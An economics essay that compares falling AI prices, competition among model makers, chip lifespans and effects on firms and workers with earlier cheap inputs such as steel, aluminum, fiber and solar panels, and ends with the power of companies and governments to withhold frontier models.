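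Some cases do not fit this pattern, however. Narayanan and Kapur themselves cite an estimate that American railroads returned 15 percent a year on their capital through 1860. That figure is not decisive, because it includes indirect returns, some of which probably went to people other than the shareholders. Andrew Carnegie is a clearer exception. He built some of the largest steelworks of the era, kept them running through a long depression and sold his company for about $480 million.

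Phone and cable companies also spent heavily on their networks during the fiber boom. The cable companies lost money at first, but most companies in both groups survived to collect monthly payments from the homes they reached. The number of rivals, rather than a stage theory, explains why they did better than Global Crossing. A carrier with fiber between New York and Chicago had a dozen competitors on the route, while a local phone company usually had one.

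## AI: falling prices, few model makers and the firms that use them

The companies that make the best AI models have more rivals than a local phone company and fewer than a fiber carrier. As of late 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google lead. Chinese companies such as DeepSeek follow some months behind with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Researchers agree that AI has become much cheaper since 2023, but their estimates of the rate differ enormously.

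### How fast a fixed level of ability got cheaper

One way to measure the price of AI is to pick a test score and find the cheapest model that reaches it at each date. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, did this for the research group Epoch AI, using five tests of mathematics, science and games of skill. The cost of reaching a given score fell about 47 percent a quarter, or 13-fold a year. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, calculate that this cost fell six times as fast as the price of computing and 54 times as fast as the price of electricity in the century before 1973.

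The price of AI has fallen unusually fast for answering questions on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 model could score 75 percent for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for $0.0004 a question. *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* (Tabarrok, 2026) puts the decline at roughly 725-fold. At the average rate, the price would have fallen only 40- to 50-fold.

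Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, found that prices fell more slowly, by 5- to 10-fold a year, between April 2024 and November 2025. They attribute about a threefold yearly gain to better algorithms and the rest to cheaper hardware and stronger competition. Using sales on the AI marketplace OpenRouter, Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, found that the quality-adjusted price fell by about 70 percent a year.

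The lowest estimates come from *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026), which compares two standard ways of building a price index. One follows each model's own price. If a company sells a model for $10 per million tokens, then releases a better one at $10 without changing the old one's price, this index stays the same, although $10 now buys more. The other method estimates how price varies with ability across all the models on sale each month, then uses that to calculate the price of a constant level of ability.

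| Source | What the estimate tracks | Period | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roodman | Cheapest way to reach a test score | 2023 to 2026 | about 92% |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Cost of running a test, at a given score | April 2024 to November 2025 | 80% to 90% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Price of inference, adjusted for quality | 2024 to 2026 | about 70% |
| Zhu | List price per token, adjusted for ability | January 2025 to July 2026 | about 40% |
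| Zhu | List price per token of each existing model | January 2025 to July 2026 | about 7% |

The first two estimates describe a buyer who always switches to the cheapest adequate model. Zhu's estimate of 40 percent a year covers everything on sale, including expensive models that such a buyer would avoid. It is uncertain, with a range of about 10 to 60 percent, and the index did not fall between January and July 2026. A decline of 40 percent a year would be a little slower than the fall in computing prices between 1980 and 2006. Whether AI is getting cheaper faster than any earlier input therefore depends on the type of buyer.

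All these measures also rely on test scores, which can mislead if a model's training data included the questions. Zhu found signs of this in six of the nine tests that could be checked. Excluding those six barely changed the ranking of models but made the estimated price decline much slower under two of three statistical methods. Companies may have gained less extra ability for their money than the scores indicate.

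### Why total spending rose

The best models have not become cheaper. Du found no steady decline in flagship prices and attributes this to "reasoning" models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before answering and cost 31.5 times as much on average as other models. Gundlach and colleagues found that running a frontier model through a test costs 3 to 18 times more each year, because the models are getting larger and using more tokens.

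Customers have mostly used the savings to buy better models. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) shows that the price of a given level of ability falls steeply. Yet the average price customers pay per token stayed fairly flat, according to an earlier summary of the work, also published under that title (Stanford Digital Economy Lab, 2025). The ability score of the median token sold rose from 0.30 to 0.44 during 2025 (Demirer and colleagues, later journal version).

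Use has grown much faster than prices have fallen. OpenRouter handled 12 billion tokens a week in February 2024 and 164 trillion in October 2026. Lower prices alone would not explain this, since Demirer and colleagues estimate that a 10 percent price cut raises use by a little more than 10 percent in the short run. That leaves spending about the same. Most of the growth must have come from new customers and from models that could do more, such as agents that work through long tasks on their own.

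Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. The five largest technology companies spent more than $400 billion on equipment and buildings in 2025, and *AI doesn't end scarcity. It relocates it* (Candelon, Andres and Manchon, 2026) cites a forecast that this spending would rise by another 75 percent in 2026.

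### The model makers' losses and Nvidia's profits

OpenAI spent more than $100 million to train GPT-4, which it released in 2023, and a frontier training run now costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The final training run is a small part of the cost of remaining a leading developer. *Epoch AI's top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* cites press reports that most of OpenAI's computers in 2024 were used mainly for experiments, rather than for serving customers or training models for release.

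OpenAI had sales of about $13 billion in 2025. In the third quarter of 2026 it reportedly took in about $10 billion and had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion. Anthropic had completed its first profitable quarter by August 2026, but its spending on computing was growing about fourfold a year.

Much of this money goes to Nvidia. In November 2026 Nvidia reported quarterly sales of $115.8 billion and a net profit of $65.3 billion, or about 56% of sales, twice Intel's margin in 1997. Nvidia's chips are fast, and because programmers have written software for them for almost twenty years, a customer that changes supplier has to adapt its programs.

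Nvidia's largest customers are designing their own chips to reduce their dependence on it, and Google has gone furthest. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom, which helps Google make its chips, doubled the computing power of its shipments between the second and third quarters of 2026. Nvidia's lead is easier to challenge than TSMC's because a new chip design doesn't need a new factory, though TSMC still manufactures most of these designs.

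### Whether AI is a natural monopoly

Korinek and Vipra argue that the costs of AI favor concentration among model makers. A company pays to train a model once, however many customers use it, and one model can serve programmers, lawyers and teachers. A new company also needs chips, data and skilled engineers, all of which are scarce, and a model maker allied with a cloud company may get chips more easily. Korinek and Vipra describe competition in 2024 as fierce, but they think the market could tip toward one company if its sales paid for a better model, which then brought in more sales.

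Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, reply that the training cost should be judged against the size of the market. If training a model costs $1 billion and answering everyone's questions costs $5 billion, one company could serve the market for $6 billion and two could do it for $7 billion, only 17 percent more. They use roughly these figures for OpenAI, whose sales were then above $10 billion.

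Including all the experiments in the fixed cost gives a single company a larger cost advantage. If each company has to spend $10 billion on research to keep up, and serving the whole market costs another $5 billion, one company can do it for $15 billion, but two need $25 billion between them. Goldstein and Salib acknowledge that critics make a similar point about research costs at DeepSeek, whose V3 model beat GPT-4 after a training run that cost just over $5 million. They reply that the research is now done, so anyone can repeat the run at that price.

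Goldstein and Salib's best argument is that followers can catch up at a much lower cost. Epoch AI researchers estimated that the cost of training a model to a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a model that costs $1 billion to train today would cost about $125 million in two years. Goldstein and Salib compare this to a railroad industry in which the price of laying track halved every eight months, so the first company's head start would soon mean little.

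Followers offer customers cheap models but earn little of the revenue. Demirer and colleagues found that open models cost about 90 percent less than closed models of the same measured ability, yet accounted for less than 30 percent of tokens. At a tenth of the price, 30 percent of tokens would bring in about 4 percent of revenue. Tabarrok adds that the leading companies also sell models with older levels of ability at rapidly falling prices, which makes open models less of a threat to them.

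Some American companies use Chinese open models. In November 2026 the Republican chairs of two US House committees reported that Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor were among them. The chairs called this a security risk and wanted to bar the models from federal contract work. One attraction for the companies is that once a developer has published a model's parameters, it cannot raise the price of that model or take it away.

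Another worry was that the most popular model would collect the most user data and improve fastest. Goldstein and Salib think this has mattered less since late 2024, when companies began to rely heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a model practices on problems with checkable answers. Their evidence is weaker for work without checkable answers. Narayanan and Kapur expect model makers to want records of how their agents perform inside customers' businesses. They point out that one willing customer in each industry might be enough to start.

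Goldstein and Salib advise governments to leave the model market alone for now, since a little market power rewards innovation. They set aside chips and cloud computing, where they agree markets look more concentrated.

### Five conditions for a price war

Narayanan and Kapur go further than Goldstein and Salib. They think model inference meets the conditions for Bertrand competition unusually well, and they expect this competition to leave model makers with almost nothing to cover their investments.

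Their main condition is that models are interchangeable, and test scores support this. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that on tests of work such as tax and corporate finance, as little as 3 percentage points separated the top 15 models. Purchases support it less, because few customers would pay ten times as much for a closed model if they saw models with equal scores as equal. Fradkin's *Demand for LLMs* (2025) found that some new models drew business from rivals while others mostly brought in new users. Toulouse School of Economics' *How should AI be priced?* predicts a split market, in which customers with simple needs use open models and those with valuable work pay for the best.

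Goldstein and Salib also argue that differences between models make monopoly less likely. They may be right, but differences that let several companies survive also let each of them charge more, which undermines their forecast that AI companies could end up with margins of around 1 percent.

A price war is more likely if rivals have similar costs. Narayanan and Kapur argue that AI companies do, because research spreads quickly and they train their models in much the same way. The companies' costs were probably more alike in 2023 than they are today. Google now runs its models mostly on chips of its own design, while OpenAI still buys much of its computing from companies that pay Nvidia's margin. If Google's cost per token is lower, it can make a profit at a price that would lose OpenAI money.

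Price competition also depends on each company being able to serve the whole market. A data center, unlike a railroad, can serve customers almost anywhere, but there are too few chips. Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that demand still exceeded supply, even though the industry's capacity to run agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year. While every company is short of capacity, none gains much by undercutting the others. This may be why Zhu's index stopped falling in 2026, although the index is too imprecise to be sure.

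Narayanan and Kapur expect the shortage of computing capacity to end, while the research firm SemiAnalysis expects it to protect AI companies' margins. Fiber companies could add capacity by changing the lasers on their cables, but AI companies have to wait for chip factories, power plants and grid connections, so the shortage could last for years. Memory-chip makers also had shortages, and their prices collapsed once new factories opened.

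Model makers can change their prices freely, and Narayanan and Kapur think collusion is unlikely because makers of slightly weaker models would undercut any agreement. So far the leading companies have competed mainly by releasing new models. Zhang and colleagues found that the makers of closed models changed their posted prices in fewer than 5 percent of months, and that rivals' price cuts explained almost none of the business a model lost.

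The last condition is that customers can leave easily. On OpenRouter, a customer can switch models by changing one line of text, and the typical frontier model loses half its revenue share within twelve weeks. Newer models from other companies take about four-fifths of that loss. A model's share halves in nine weeks in programming and seven months in role-play, and it does not decline in translation.

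Zhang and colleagues point out that OpenRouter's customers are more willing to switch than most. Demirer and colleagues, who also had data from Microsoft's cloud, found that most firms use one model for most of their work, though more now try several. A company that has tested a model for months on its own documents will not replace it over a small price difference.

The conditions hold fairly well for ordinary tasks that many models can do, but poorly for the hardest work, where model makers now earn most of their money. If the best models stopped improving, other models would be able to do more and more of that work, and prices would probably approach marginal cost.

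### Selling products and workers

Narayanan and Kapur expect the model makers to sell products that customers find harder to leave than a model, and do not conclude that these companies will fail. ChatGPT already brings in most of OpenAI's revenue. The most ambitious product is an AI agent that works like an employee, such as Claude Tag, which Anthropic introduced in June 2026. An agent on every team would gradually learn how a company works. If the company could not transfer that knowledge to another supplier, replacing the agent would be like replacing a large part of the staff at once.

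Model makers may have several other ways to keep customers, though the evidence varies. Some users become attached to a model's manner, and when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o in 2025, complaints led it to bring the model back. Long contracts seem less effective, since large customers will insist on being able to leave, and the CMA found that similar agreements did little harm to competition in cloud services. OpenAI's store for custom chatbots failed to attract enough developers to lock anyone in.

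Bundling may be the strongest method, but it favors companies that already sell office software. Microsoft can add its Copilot assistant to software that a firm has bought for years, and Google can do the same with Gemini. OpenAI and Anthropic have no comparable product to attach their models to. They also have trouble accessing customers' records, which are mostly stored in systems run by companies such as Salesforce and SAP.

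Narayanan and Kapur argue that the model makers need such products because recovering $4 trillion to $8 trillion of investment in five years on a 5 percent margin would take $16 trillion to $32 trillion of sales a year. Their calculation overstates the problem because companies normally deduct the cost of their equipment before calculating a net margin, so sales would already have paid for much of the investment.

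When model makers move into products, they also start competing with their own customers. In June 2025 Anthropic cut off most of its direct supply of Claude models to Windsurf, a small company that made a coding tool, after reports that OpenAI was going to buy the company. American Tin Plate had done the same to the dipperies that needed its steel sheets. But Windsurf was in a much better position than the dipperies because it could still buy other companies' models and get Claude through resellers.

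### Which firms use AI

Large firms adopted AI first. In a 2024 study based on a Census Bureau survey, the economist Kristina McElheran and colleagues found that fewer than 6 percent of American firms used AI in 2018, but most very large firms did. By late 2026, about a quarter of American businesses used it.

Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office, asks firms with at least ten employees whether they use AI, and the results show how the gap in use between large and small firms has changed.

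| Firm size | Share using AI, 2024 | Share using AI, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 to 49 employees | 11% | 17% |
| 50 to 249 employees | 21% | 30% |
| 250 or more employees | 41% | 55% |

Large firms were 3.7 times as likely as small ones to use AI in 2024 and 3.2 times as likely in 2025. Small firms are catching up in relative terms, although the gap in percentage points grew. The surveys behind these figures count a firm where two people use a chatbot the same as one that has rebuilt its operations around AI, and they leave out the smallest businesses. In US data from 2023 and 2024, firms with fewer than five employees were more likely to use AI than somewhat larger ones.

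A chatbot subscription costs about $20 a month per person and needs no technical staff, so AI should be easier for small firms to adopt than the custom software that helped large retailers. But the cost of connecting an AI agent to a company's records, testing it and checking its work is closer to the fixed cost of custom software.

### AI and firm growth

In a 2024 study of AI and firm growth, the economist Tania Babina and colleagues used employees' résumés and job advertisements to estimate how much American companies invested in AI workers in the 2010s. Companies whose AI investment was one standard deviation above average had about 20 percent more sales growth over eight years. They grew mainly by introducing new products, and showed little sign of producing more cheaply.

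The gains from AI went mostly to firms that were already large, and industries that invested more in AI became more concentrated. Because firms that were growing anyway might have hired more AI specialists, the economists used the fact that some firms had long recruited from universities that happened to be strong in AI research, and the result held. But the AI of the 2010s mostly meant prediction systems that companies built with their own data and staff. Small firms can now rent models, so the advantage of size may be smaller.

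Experiments with newer systems give mixed results. In a study published in 2025, Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond followed more than 5,000 customer-support agents at a software company. An AI tool that suggested replies raised the number of problems they solved per hour by about 15 percent. The least experienced agents gained about 30 percent, while the best agents gained hardly anything. Nicholas Otis and colleagues gave small-business owners in Kenya an AI adviser and found no average effect on sales or profits. Owners who had been doing well improved by more than 15 percent, but struggling owners did about 8 percent worse, apparently because the struggling owners asked about harder problems.

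These results suggest that AI helps weak performers on well-defined tasks and strong performers when they have to decide what to do. If so, AI could narrow differences between workers within a firm and widen differences between firms.

Americans filed about 3.5 million applications to start a business in 2019 and more than 5 million a year from 2021 to 2024. AI did not start this increase, which began with a jump in 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT. Better evidence of an effect from AI comes from Carta, which manages share ownership for startups. In its data, the share of new startups with a single founder rose from about 24 percent in 2019 to 36 percent in the first half of 2025. Some of that rise also came before ChatGPT, and the figures do not show how many of these firms will last.

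### Whether headquarters will take over local decisions

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig base their prediction that AI will shift control to headquarters on a model of incentives. A café manager who owns the shop has more reason to learn what the neighborhood likes, because that effort still pays if the deal with the chain falls through. Against this, headquarters can coordinate many shops. If it can handle only some of them, central ownership is certain to be better when

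λ > (N ÷ K) × (1 + α × (N + 1) ÷ (N − 1))

N is the number of shops and K is the number whose information headquarters can process. λ is how many times more valuable a manager's effort becomes when headquarters coordinates the shops, and α is the share of that effort's value (before coordination) that the manager could get alone.

Suppose a chain has 100 cafés and α is 0.2. If headquarters can process information from only 20 of them, central ownership wins when coordination makes a manager's effort about six times as valuable. If AI lets headquarters process information from all 100, 1.2 times is enough. Central ownership can also win below these thresholds. The formula assumes that headquarters can obtain the local knowledge, which Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect AI to make possible too. If AI could not, local owners would do better.

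Their examples predate modern AI. In the 1980s Mrs. Fields Cookies used a computer system to tell each store when to mix dough, what to bake and when to give out free samples. Walmart linked its stores to headquarters by satellite from 1987, and central managers then chose what each store stocked. Single-shop businesses' share of American retail sales and jobs fell from about half in 1977 to a third in 2007. Better roads, cheap imports and bulk buying also helped chains, so the decline is weak evidence about the role of knowledge.

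Brynjolfsson and Hitzig give several reasons why decisions might stay local. AI systems still do badly on rare cases with little data, where someone on the spot is most useful. A distant controller can be too slow for a trading system or a drone. Laws may require a human doctor or pilot, and people may prefer one. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect most of these exceptions to cover a shrinking part of the economy as AI improves.

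If AI gives local owners the knowledge that headquarters holds, independent shops may become more practical. A café owner can already ask a chatbot to plan stock or draft a lease, work that used to require a head office or a consultant. The support tool in the 2025 study worked partly by passing on the habits of the best agents, and a small company can rent a similar one. But the café owner still lacks a chain's buying power and its records from other shops.

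Managers may also withhold their most useful knowledge. They have good reason to do so if they expect an AI system to take over their jobs, and the system can't learn that knowledge unless someone records it.

Research on older technology suggests that whether a technology centralizes decisions depends on what it does. In a 2014 study of American and European manufacturers, the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found that software giving plant managers better information was associated with more local control, while internal networks that made it easier to ask headquarters were associated with less. AI does both, and Brynjolfsson and Hitzig leave it to future research to determine whether firms that adopt it move decisions to the center.

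## Whether the five cases are a fair guide to AI

Anyone who uses the histories of steel, fasteners, electricity, computing and bandwidth to predict what AI will do assumes that these five are typical of inputs that became many times cheaper, that the same causes explain who gained in each, and that those causes also operate in AI. If any of these assumptions is false, the prediction could be wrong even if the histories are accurate.

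The five cases probably overstate how much of a cost saving buyers usually get. Steel and the others are on the list because they became cheap for buyers. If the makers of some other input had kept most of their savings, it would have stayed expensive and been left out. This matters less for AI, which has already become cheap enough to be included.

### Aluminum and solar panels

Before 1886 aluminum cost about as much as silver, according to the American Chemical Society's *Production of Aluminum*. That February Charles Martin Hall made the metal by passing an electric current through aluminum oxide dissolved in a molten mineral. His backers formed the Pittsburgh Reduction Company, later renamed Alcoa. A pound of aluminum cost about $8 in 1887, 33 cents in 1900 and 22 cents in 1910.

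Patents protected the Pittsburgh company at first. In 1891 it charged $1.50 a pound for aluminum while a rival, Cowles, sold it for as little as $1. The Pittsburgh company sued, and during the trial the judge barred Cowles from increasing its output or selling below a price set by the Pittsburgh company, which chose $1.50 (Hanners, 2017).

The patents had expired by 1909, as LexPlug's *United States v. Aluminum Co. of America* notes, but Alcoa remained the only American maker of new aluminum until the 1940s. It owned good ore deposits and water-power sites, and a tariff kept out some foreign metal. It also built plants ahead of demand, which would have left few customers for a newcomer. The monopoly ended only because the US government built aluminum plants for the Second World War and afterward sold many of them to two other companies, Reynolds and Kaiser. In its 1964 decision *United States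 v. Aluminum Company of America*, the Supreme Court still described Alcoa's markets as highly concentrated.

None of the five cases includes a national monopoly that lasted as long as the one in American aluminum without a network of wires to protect it. US Steel, for example, lost half its share in about thirty years. But aluminum buyers did well while they had only one American supplier.

Solar panels went almost the opposite way. The price per watt of capacity fell from more than $100 in 1976, in recent dollars, to about 10 cents for the cheapest panels in 2025. About a third of Australian homes now have rooftop panels, though large solar farms still produce much of the world's solar power. Chinese factories make more than 80 percent of all panels. The biggest Chinese companies compete so hard that several lost money in 2024, when the industry could make roughly twice as many panels as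 the world was buying.

Buyers depend on China only for new solar panels. If China stopped exporting them, people who already had panels would keep their electricity, because a panel lasts 25 years or more.

Adding these two cases does not give a clearer average, because cheap aluminum came with a lasting monopoly and cheap solar panels came with a price war among makers in a single country. The five cases are a fair sample only in that their results differ about as much as these two do.

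### How the date and the market boundary change the answer

Alcoa's lawyers and the government argued for years about how large its market share was. According to EBSCO's *Alcoa Is Convicted of Violating the Sherman Antitrust Act*, the company had 90 percent of the market counting only new metal, including what Alcoa used in its own factories. Adding recycled scrap reduced its share to 64 percent, and then leaving out the metal it used itself reduced it to 33 percent. In 1945 an appeals court chose 90 percent and found Alcoa guilty. The court thought 64 percent might not be a monopoly and 33 percent certainly was not. In the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, Alcoa alone would contribute 8,100 points at a 90 percent share and 1,089 at 33 percent.

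The same thing happens with most of the other inputs.

| Input | Looks concentrated | Looks dispersed |
|---|---|---|
| Steel | US Steel had two-thirds of the American market in 1901 | US Steel had one-third by the 1930s |
| Memory chips | Three companies have had more than 90 percent since 2013 | About twenty companies made them in the mid-1990s |
| Personal computers, 1997 | Index above 8,000 for operating systems | Index under 1,000 for PC makers |
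| Solar panels | One country makes more than 80 percent | The largest company makes about 15 percent |
| AI models, 2026 | Index of 5,539 by country | Index of 1,149 by company, on OpenRouter |

Someone could truthfully cite the middle column as evidence that cheap inputs concentrate power, or the right-hand column as evidence of the reverse.

The five cases are harder to apply to AI because its market is so young. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Intel led early in memory chips and IBM in personal computers, but both lost those leads within fifteen years. In aluminum, the early leader stayed ahead for half a century. The present shares of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are therefore weak evidence about who will lead in 2040.

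### Why suppliers kept so little

Makers of these inputs usually kept a small part of the value they created, and researchers disagree about why. Kshirsagar points to three limits on railroads, electric utilities and telephone carriers. Regulators eventually capped their rates. The companies could not see which customers were using the service most profitably. They also could not easily enter their customers' trades, since a company learns little about growing wheat from running a railroad. Narayanan and Kapur think competition would have squeezed margins anyway, though they accept that the history is open to dispute and so rely partly on theory.

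Steel and long-distance fiber are good tests of how competition affects prices. Regulation cannot explain what happened in either industry, because no American regulator set their prices the way state commissions set electricity rates. Competition explains it fairly well. Internet transit prices collapsed once many national networks were competing, and the markups of steel minimills shrank as more of them opened. Prices held where rivals were missing, as with US Steel's rails.

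Airlines, which Narayanan and Kapur also studied, support the same conclusion. They put airlines' typical net margins at 2 to 4 percent and say the industry has lost investors money for eight decades. American regulators controlled fares only until 1978, so the rules cannot be the main reason for poor returns both before and after that date. Kshirsagar's own account of railroads raises a similar doubt. The law Congress passed in 1887 to regulate them had little effect for nearly two decades, and many railroads had gone bankrupt by then.

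Electricity supports Kshirsagar's argument better. A household had one possible supplier, so competition could not have protected it. But studies of early state commissions found little sign that the commissions lowered prices, and aluminum shows that an unregulated monopolist may cut its price substantially. Regulation probably did more to curb the holding companies than to lower the price of electricity.

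Suppliers were also more involved in their customers' trades than Kshirsagar suggests. American Steel and Wire sold wire to small nail factories while selling its own nails for less than theirs. Alcoa did something similar with aluminum sheet, which courts called an unlawful price "squeeze" (recounted in a later ruling, *United States v. Aluminum Co. of America*, 1950). But both companies went only one step down the supply chain, and no steel company tried to take over every business that used steel.

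The dispute matters for AI because no regulator caps the price of inference. If Kshirsagar is right about the past, AI buyers now lack the protection that rate regulation gave. If Narayanan and Kapur are right, buyers are safe as long as several companies sell models that can replace each other.

### What AI sellers can see and do

Kshirsagar argues that AI sellers escape all three limits. They can set any price they like. They can tell from the requests they receive which applications are succeeding. Microsoft and Google already sell the office software that many of those applications would compete with. He describes customers as "renting cognition." Netflix ran its own programs on the computers it rented from Amazon, while a company that builds on an AI model leaves much of the thinking to the supplier.

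How much this matters depends on whether the supplier has rivals. Suppose a sole supplier has two customers, and each buys a million tokens that cost $1 to produce. The tokens save one customer $10 and the other $6. If the supplier must charge both the same price, it does best at $6, which earns it $5 from each and leaves the first customer $4 better off. If it can see what each customer does with the tokens and charge accordingly, it can ask almost $10 and almost $6, and its profit rises from $10 to nearly $14. But if a rival has an equally good model, both customers pay about $1, and the supplier can't use what it knows about their business to charge more.

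AI companies have so far charged mostly by the token or by subscription, which is closer to a utility's rate than to a share of the customer's gains. Narayanan and Kapur discuss charging for results instead, such as a fee for each support request that an AI resolves. They think this is unlikely to happen soon, because the two sides would have to agree on what counts as a result. Customers could pack several problems into one request, and the supplier could close requests without solving them.

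Seeing usage also shows a supplier which trades are worth entering, an advantage that competition on price does not remove. Online retail offers a precedent. In 2022 Amazon promised European regulators, among other things, to stop using independent sellers' private data to help its own competing shop.

Kshirsagar's *Lifespan of AI Chips* also links market structure to alliances between model makers and cloud companies, mainly Microsoft with OpenAI, Amazon with Anthropic, and Google with its own models. Microsoft had invested about $13 billion in OpenAI by late 2025. A cloud company can give its partner cheap computing while customers are choosing a supplier, and outsiders cannot match the price.

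These alliances have turned out looser than that. OpenAI now also rents computing power from Oracle and Amazon. Anthropic sells its models through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and it listed its shares in November 2026. But the looser arrangement also harms competition, because a cloud company that holds shares in several model makers has less reason to want any of them to start a price war.

Kshirsagar names open-weight models as the main reply to this. A firm that runs such a model on its own machines keeps its use private, and no supplier can later raise the model's price. Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* compared eleven open models with eight closed ones. The cheapest open model did a task for about a fifth of the price of a closed model of comparable ability. Ornn runs a market in AI computing, so it has an interest in the result, but other estimates of the gap are at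 least as large.

Open models limit what suppliers can charge for ordinary work, though much less for work that needs frontier models. Open models also depend on someone continuing to pay for training, and a company that gives its model away can stop doing so with its next version.

### How long AI chips last

The three earlier booms that Kshirsagar discusses left behind tracks, power plants and fiber that worked for decades, so newcomers could buy them cheaply after a crash. In late 2025 he argued that AI chips would not leave a similar legacy, because they wear out or become obsolete in one to three years. Cloud companies spread the cost over five or six years in their accounts. Chips bought for $40 billion cost about $13 billion a year over three years but less than $7 billion a year over six. The longer period makes a company's AI business look more profitable than it is, and lets the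 company charge less than a newcomer whose investors see the true cost.

Gulf News' *AI's $400-billion problem* quotes the analyst Gil Luria, who expected chips to lose 85 to 90 percent of their market value within three to four years. It also cites a 9 percent annual failure rate from a Meta study.

Zeoli (2026), in *How Long Does a GPU Last?*, traces the 9 percent figure to Meta, which ran 16,384 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 54 days and had 220 interruptions from faults in the chips or their memory. That rate equals about nine interruptions a year for every hundred chips, but most of these faults need only a restart. One university computing center replaced 0.36 percent of its A100s, an older chip, each year, and 0.82 percent of its H100s. The H100 figure is based on only two replacements in five months, so the true rate could easily be half or double that, which is still far below 9 percent.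 Cloud companies have generally retired chips after seven to nine years, for reasons other than failure.

Obsolescence was always the stronger half of the argument. *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025), a follow-up Kshirsagar wrote for Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, reported that the rent on an Nvidia H100 chip had fallen from more than $8 an hour to $2.10. Kshirsagar thought the owners were recovering little more than their running costs, and expected Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, about 25 times as efficient, to make H100s not worth running.

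H100 rents then rose to $3.28 an hour in September 2026, 22 percent more than a month before, according to the South Korean news report *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026). A B200, one of the newer Blackwell chips, rented for $6.75. Including its share of the server, an H100 draws about 1.3 kilowatts and a B200 about 1.8. An owner short of electricity therefore earned about $2.50 an hour per kilowatt with the old chip and $3.75 with the new one. The new chip earned 50 percent more, but that was before paying for it, so there was no rush to scrap H100s. Tom's Hardware's *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit* reports that the cloud company CoreWeave has rented out A100s, a 2020 design, under contracts that run into 2029.

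The claim that chips last one to three years was therefore wrong, at least for the chips of 2020 and 2022. The claim about a crash is untested. Old chips are earning well because new ones are scarce, but in a crash new ones would be plentiful, and a bankrupt company's H100s might sell for very little. A newcomer could then buy them and run open models on them, which is roughly what happened with fiber, but would have a few years to use them rather than twenty-five.

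### When the input can replace the people who use it

Market shares compare sellers, so they do not measure how much bargaining power workers have inside a firm. AI could change that power without changing any company's share.

Suppose a shop has $1,000 a day left after paying for materials. Its four clerks earn $150 each and the owner keeps $400. If the clerks strike, the owner loses that $400, so they have some power to ask for more. But if AI agents can do each clerk's job for $50 a day, the owner can replace all four for $200 and keep $800. A strike would then cost the owner nothing, and a clerk who wants to stay could ask for little more than $50.

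Who gets the $400 saving depends on competition. If other shops also use agents, it goes to customers as lower prices. If only one company sells the agents, that company can charge almost $150 for each and keep nearly all of the saving. The clerks get none of it in either case.

The owner's bargaining position gets worse once the clerks have left. Narayanan and Kapur note that companies selling "digital workers" are aiming at everything the economy spends on labor, which is far more than it spends on software. They also warn that people who rely on AI lose the skill to do the work unaided. A shop that could no longer run without its agents would be unable to threaten a return to clerks, so a sole supplier might charge even more than $150.

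Earlier inputs replaced workers too. In Wheeling, wire-nail machines took over much of the nailers' trade. But the new machines still needed people to run them, and the people they displaced could find work that no machine could do. When North Carolina's factories switched to electric power, their average wages rose because cheap power complemented their workers.

AI could also work this way, as long as it does only part of a job. The person who checks its work or deals with the customer might then earn more. This would no longer hold if AI could do the rest of the job too, and AI companies are trying to build systems that can. I don't find the five cases reassuring on this point, because none of those inputs could do the work of the people who used it.

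AI could help or hurt small firms. A two-person company can now get legal and accounting help that it could never have afforded. But if the company is itself a law or accounting practice, its larger clients can use AI to do that work themselves.

### Who can withhold the best models

In April 2026 Anthropic announced a model called Claude Mythos and said it would not offer it to the public, because hackers could use it to break into computer networks. In June it released a restricted version, Claude Fable 5. *Anthropic releases ‘safe’ version of its Mythos AI technology* (The Straits Times, 2026) describes both events. The company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said it had held Mythos back for four months and turned away firms controlled from China (Constantin, *“I take responsibility”: Amodei defends Anthropic's race to the top*, 2026).

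Days after the June release, the US government used the same kind of power over Anthropic. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that an order on June 12 barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. To comply, Anthropic had to switch off both models for every customer. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports that the government lifted the ban about three weeks later, after Anthropic agreed to report malicious use and cooperate on security. The government kept the right to restore the ban. OpenAI had meanwhile limited GPT-5.6 to approved partners at the government's request. Some European lawmakers called the American power a "kill switch".

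In November Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until it improved the filters that block misuse. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes him calling such delays costly. A monopolist normally holds back supply to raise its price, but Anthropic says it gave up sales for safety, and the lost revenue makes that believable.

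Whatever its motive, though, a company that holds a model nobody can buy has the power to decide who gets to use it, including its own staff. No measure of market share would show this power, because the model has no sales.

This kind of control appeared in the earlier cases too. American Tin Plate refused steel sheets to small coating firms, and the United States stopped TSMC from making chips for Huawei. Control over AI takes effect faster, because a customer loses the service the moment the supplier turns it off. Solar panels keep working after an embargo, and chipmakers had stocks of gallium when China cut off supplies. Electric utilities could also cut customers off immediately, but regulators required them to serve everyone in their territory, a duty AI companies don't have.

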